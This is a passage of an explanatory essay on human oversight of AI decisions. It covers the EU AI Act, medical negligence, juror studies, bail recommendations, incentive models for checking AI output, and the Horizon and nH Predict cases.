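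None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates.

| Kind of system | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as those in education and asylum | 2 December 2027 |
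| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system already in use before the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an old, unchanged system for years without meeting these requirements. However, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if unchanged.

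Even when the duties apply, Article 14 guarantees that an overseer can reverse the AI's output but contains no test for when they should. It doesn't address how accurate the AI is compared with the overseer, or what the overseer must know before departing from its answer. An organisation could comply fully even if most of its staff's overrides were wrong.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, which leaves out the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion. They warn that providers may design systems that encourage people to override the AI too often, because this looks like compliance, while the organisation using the system and the people affected bear the consequences of the extra mistakes. Alternatively, providers might just add a warning about automation bias to the instructions.

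The duty will also be hard to enforce. A single bad decision can't show that somebody relied too much on a machine, since a careful person can also agree with a wrong answer. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who examine working conditions, for example by checking time stamps to see how long each review took. The Act explicitly makes the provider responsible for making people aware of automation bias, but the deployer, the organisation using the system, controls workload and training, which also affect the bias. The Act does require deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and Laux and Ruschemeier think this should include awareness of automation bias.

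They use a hiring example to show how much the law leaves to the overseer. Suppose a provider says its system is fair if it selects women at at least 80% of the rate for men. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the rate for women is 75% of the rate for men. This is below the provider's threshold, but picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. The overseer has to decide whether this is discrimination or chance, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind them to the provider's threshold.

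### When rejecting or following an AI is negligent

Negligence law comes closer to providing a rule for when a person should have overridden an AI, though it usually applies only after someone has been harmed. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, the Oxford legal scholar Amelie Berz works out how English law should treat doctors. Under the test from the 1957 case Bolam, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did. The 1997 case Bolitho added that this opinion must withstand logical scrutiny.

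Berz argues that a doctor is not negligent merely for rejecting the advice of an AI with a better average record. An AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor in question, and a claimant would have to show that the AI's superiority was decisive for that doctor and that patient. In her view, a duty to follow the AI can arise only under three conditions.

1. The doctor was using the system lawfully and for a suitable patient.
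2. A body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, had endorsed it.
3. The doctor could understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation.

Even then, a doctor could depart from the recommendation by giving a clinical reason, such as a feature of the patient that the system was not designed for, but unease about the AI would not be enough.

Following an endorsed system would usually count as reasonable, but it could be negligent if the doctor used the system outside its intended scope or ignored clinical signs that contradicted its answer. When the consequences are grave and the system gives no discernible reason for its answer, Berz thinks the doctor may have a duty to investigate further. If an examination or laboratory test independently supports the answer, relying on it is reasonable however opaque the system is.

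Her third condition is awkward because, as in Barot's example, an AI can diagnose correctly while giving faulty reasons. If doctors have a duty to follow only systems that can explain their outputs, the law may favour a system that gives plausible reasons over one that is right more often. Doctors would also never have a duty to follow a truly opaque AI, however good its record. This protects doctors who override such a system, but gives them no legal reason to defer to it when that would be better for the patient.

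Records could matter as much as the decision. English courts can draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep evidence it had a duty to keep. In one case, an employer had not taken compulsory noise measurements, so the court viewed the injured worker's evidence more favourably. Berz argues that courts could treat a hospital the same way if it failed to record an AI's output or how its doctors responded. The AI Act will require organisations to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months. Recording why a doctor followed or overrode the AI therefore also protects the doctor.

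### A check that no human can perform

Htin approaches the question through a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. If a fault has a 1% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, the expected loss is $1,000, so it is negligent to skip a $200 precaution that would prevent it.

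Suppose a hospital buys an AI because it detects tumours from patterns that people can't see, then asks doctors to verify its findings by eye, which they can't do however hard they try. Htin says that *B*, the burden of precaution in the Hand formula, then approaches infinity, so the doctor is never negligent under the formula and injured patients may have no claim. Courts may instead reason backwards from the injury and conclude that somebody must have failed to take a precaution. A law that requires the impossible check makes this worse, because a doctor breaches it simply by using the system.

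The burden is infinite only for the doctor at the moment of decision. The hospital's burden is finite, because it could have tested the AI on its own patients, recorded disagreements or ordered a different kind of scan. Hand's formula therefore favours holding the hospital liable. Htin reaches a similar conclusion and proposes duties for deployers and developers. A deployer would be negligent if it put a person in charge of an AI without designing the work around what people can do. One suitable design would have a judge enter their reasoning before seeing a risk score. If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it had followed a recognised risk management standard.

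Under this last proposal, a developer can complete every step of a standard without showing that anyone can catch its system's errors. Green's objection to human oversight applies here too, because the paperwork could make a faulty system acceptable.

### How jurors judge doctors

Legal scholars can say what courts ought to do, but in the United States juries often decide malpractice claims. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Participants sided with the patient

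- just over 56% of the time when the case did not mention AI,
- 50% of the time when an AI had also missed the bleed, and
- nearly 75% of the time when an AI had found it.

The radiologist missed the bleed in all three versions. The AI's agreement helped the radiologist's case only a little, and the six-point difference may be chance. Its disagreement hurt the case much more. When participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong, the share who sided with the patient after both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed fell from a half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right and become more sympathetic to radiologists once they know it isn't.

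Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up with 282 participants and the same brain bleed. The AI flagged the scan, but the radiologist wrongly concluded there was no bleeding. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. Entering a decision before seeing the AI's answer may therefore protect staff legally as well as help measure overrides, but it takes extra time on every scan.

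Both experiments used written cases without lawyers or deliberation, so real juries may behave differently. The experiments also covered only missed findings. Neither tested a case in which a radiologist correctly suspected a bleed but deferred to an AI that detected none. In that situation, the doctor's own note of the suspicion could be the most damaging evidence.

The results suggest that the threat of a lawsuit pushes radiologists toward accepting an AI's flags. Rejecting a flag risks a claim for a missed bleed, while accepting a false one usually leads only to an unnecessary test. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He added that needless tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort, and that everyone pays for them. Even where doctors are free to overrule the AI, fear of liability can mean that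 a flag from either one leads to more tests. That may be the best policy for brain bleeds, but a hospital should choose it by comparing the harm of missed bleeds with the harm of unnecessary tests.

### A recommendation as cover

The prospect of blame can also make people follow an AI's recommendation when it gives them no new information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. Judges already had an algorithm's prediction of whether each defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk did not change, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction.

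She first compared low- and moderate-risk cases, where the advice changed, with high-risk cases, where it didn't. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% in the first group relative to the second. She then compared cases just below the cut-off for high risk with those just above it, before and after the change, and found a rise of about 40%.

Part of this rise may have come from judges who had been ignoring the predictions, since the new policy also told them to consider the predictions. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, she concluded that the recommendation itself had raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases close to the cut-off. She also looked at people facing minor charges who had no risk factors. Judges could easily recognise these defendants as low risk without an algorithm, but lenient decisions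 for them still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for judges. If a judge releases somebody who then commits a crime, the public can see the mistake, but a judge who followed a recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it.

Albright's results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since she did not observe what judges feared. Judges may instead have read the recommendation as a statement of how much risk the state was willing to accept, or followed it to save time. Under all three explanations, a recommendation changes decisions even if it contains no new information about the defendant. Albright also cites earlier research on sentencing guidelines in which judges' sentences moved with recommendations even when calculation errors had made them too high or too low.

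An organisation should therefore treat the wording of an AI's output as part of its rule on when staff should defer to the AI. Where it wants staff to use their own judgement, it can give them a score without a recommendation, as Allegheny County does for its middle range of scores. An explicit recommendation will make it easier for staff to defer.

### Why vigilance gets more expensive

Blame and pay are both ways to make people check an AI. In a model by the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, the better the AI is, the more an organisation has to pay to keep a person checking it. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to a summary in Knowledge at Wharton.

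*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) sets out a version of the model. The AI makes an error with probability *p*, and a person who puts in effort *e* catches it with probability *q*(*e*). The final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the person misses the error, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)). If the organisation can see only whether the final answer was right, it has to reward effort through a bonus for correct answers. But effort changes the answer only when the AI has made an error, so the person has less to gain from checking as *p* falls.

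Suppose a careful check costs the worker $1 worth of time and effort and catches 80% of errors, while a worker who doesn't check catches none. Checking raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.8*p*, so it is worthwhile for the worker only if

bonus × 0.8*p* ≥ $1.

Suppose also that each error costs the organisation $5,000.

| AI's error rate | Expected loss that a check prevents | Bonus needed for each correct answer |
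|---|---|---|
| 10% | $400 | $12.50 |
| 1% | $40 | $125 |
| 0.1% | $4 | $1,250 |

At an error rate of 1%, a check that takes $1 of effort prevents $40 of losses, so it is worth doing. But nearly every answer is right whether or not anybody checks, so the organisation has to pay the $125 bonus on nearly every case and would save money by leaving the AI unchecked. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that if pay depends only on whether the answers are right, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfect accuracy.

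Fining the worker $125 for each error that gets through would create the same incentive much more cheaply, since only 0.2% of cases would lead to a fine. Severe blame for rare failures similarly encourages vigilance at little cost to the organisation and transfers the risk to the worker, which helps to explain why organisations tolerate the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. But blame also fails when the AI is opaque and the worker can't recognise its errors, because the 80% in the formula is then close to zero and no bonus or fine is large enough to create the incentive.

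In the model, people respond only to money, but many nurses and social workers would check carefully without a bonus. Still, professional pride doesn't remove the underlying problem that almost all of their checking finds nothing.

An organisation can pay less for attention by planting known errors among the cases and rewarding people for catching them. If 5% of cases were planted errors and the AI got 1% of the others wrong, the bonus in the example would fall from $125 to about $21. The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones and must never take effect.

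It also helps if people can tell where the AI is weak. If all of the AI's errors fall within a recognisable tenth of the cases, an overall error rate of 1% becomes 10% within that tenth. The necessary bonus there is $12.50, and nobody has to check the other cases. Bastani and Cachon therefore recommend AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others over AI that is uniformly reliable. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested bonuses aimed at the cases where human judgement should help most. The bonuses improved the combined performance of people and AI, but they made the work more mentally demanding, and people completed fewer tasks.

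### Two institutions accused of siding with the machine

The British Post Office's Horizon scandal shows how far an institution can go in trusting a computer over people. Horizon was an accounting system built by Fujitsu that the Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. When it recorded a shortfall, the Post Office held the sub-postmasters who ran the branches responsible. Many said the system was wrong, but they had no way to prove it. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon, many of them for theft or false accounting.

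In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, had created false shortfalls in branch accounts. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose problems with the system. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

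A rule of evidence had made the sub-postmasters' position worse. Prosecutors in England and Wales once had to show that a computer was working properly before relying on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice began gathering views on whether to change the presumption.

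Horizon was not an AI, and its engineers could trace many of its faults in the code. If a defendant disputed a neural network's output, even its developer might be unable to say what had gone wrong, and a presumption that the machine works would then be almost impossible to rebut. The approach Berz suggests for hospitals is fairer, because it puts the burden of missing evidence on the party that could have kept it.

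The second case is still in dispute. In November 2023, families of patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used the algorithm's predictions to cut off payment for care that doctors considered necessary, and that employees who deviated from them risked discipline or dismissal. The news site STAT reported, from internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers set a target of keeping stays within 3% of the algorithm's prediction and later narrowed it to 1%.

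UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm decides coverage. It says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow the criteria of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

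The plaintiffs also claim that patients won more than 90% of their appeals against these refusals, and they call this the algorithm's error rate. Even if the figure is correct, it covers only the refusals that patients appealed, and the plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would be 200 appeals and at least 180 reversals, with nothing known about the other 99,800. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower.

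If the reported target existed, employees had very little freedom to override the algorithm, regardless of the written policy. If the target applied to the average across an employee's patients, an employee who gave one patient ten days more than the algorithm predicted would have had to take most of those days from other patients. The target would discourage overrides even if nobody forbade them.

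### Protecting reasoned decisions

An organisation that wants staff to use its rule has to protect them when they use it properly and the result is bad, whether they overrode the AI or deferred to it. It should not discipline a nurse who named a fact the AI lacked and departed from its advice, even if the AI turned out to be right. It also should not discipline a nurse who checked the inputs, found nothing missing and followed a system with a better record, even if the system turned out to be wrong. Protecting only overrides would encourage staff to make too many, and protecting only deference would encourage them to stop checking.

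To review a decision fairly, the reviewer should first judge it from the record made at the time, without knowing the outcome. Reviews should cover decisions that ended well as well as those that ended badly, since a careless decision can have a good result. Managers should also remove any target based on how closely staff agree with the AI.

Protection of this kind shouldn't cover somebody who ignores a recorded allergy or watches television instead of the road. It also doesn't oblige an organisation to keep relying on people with poor judgement. If most of somebody's 200 overrides were wrong, the organisation can offer training or take away the power to override, without punishing that person for any single case. An employer can promise not to discipline staff and to pay their legal costs, but it can't stop a patient from suing or a professional regulator from investigating.

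The rule needs a named owner senior enough to change it or suspend the AI. The owner decides how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, reads the results of the override log and approves each new version of the system. Staff who think the rule is wrong then know whom to tell, unlike the sub-postmasters. If a nurse follows the rule and the patient dies, the owner should be the one to explain it to the family.
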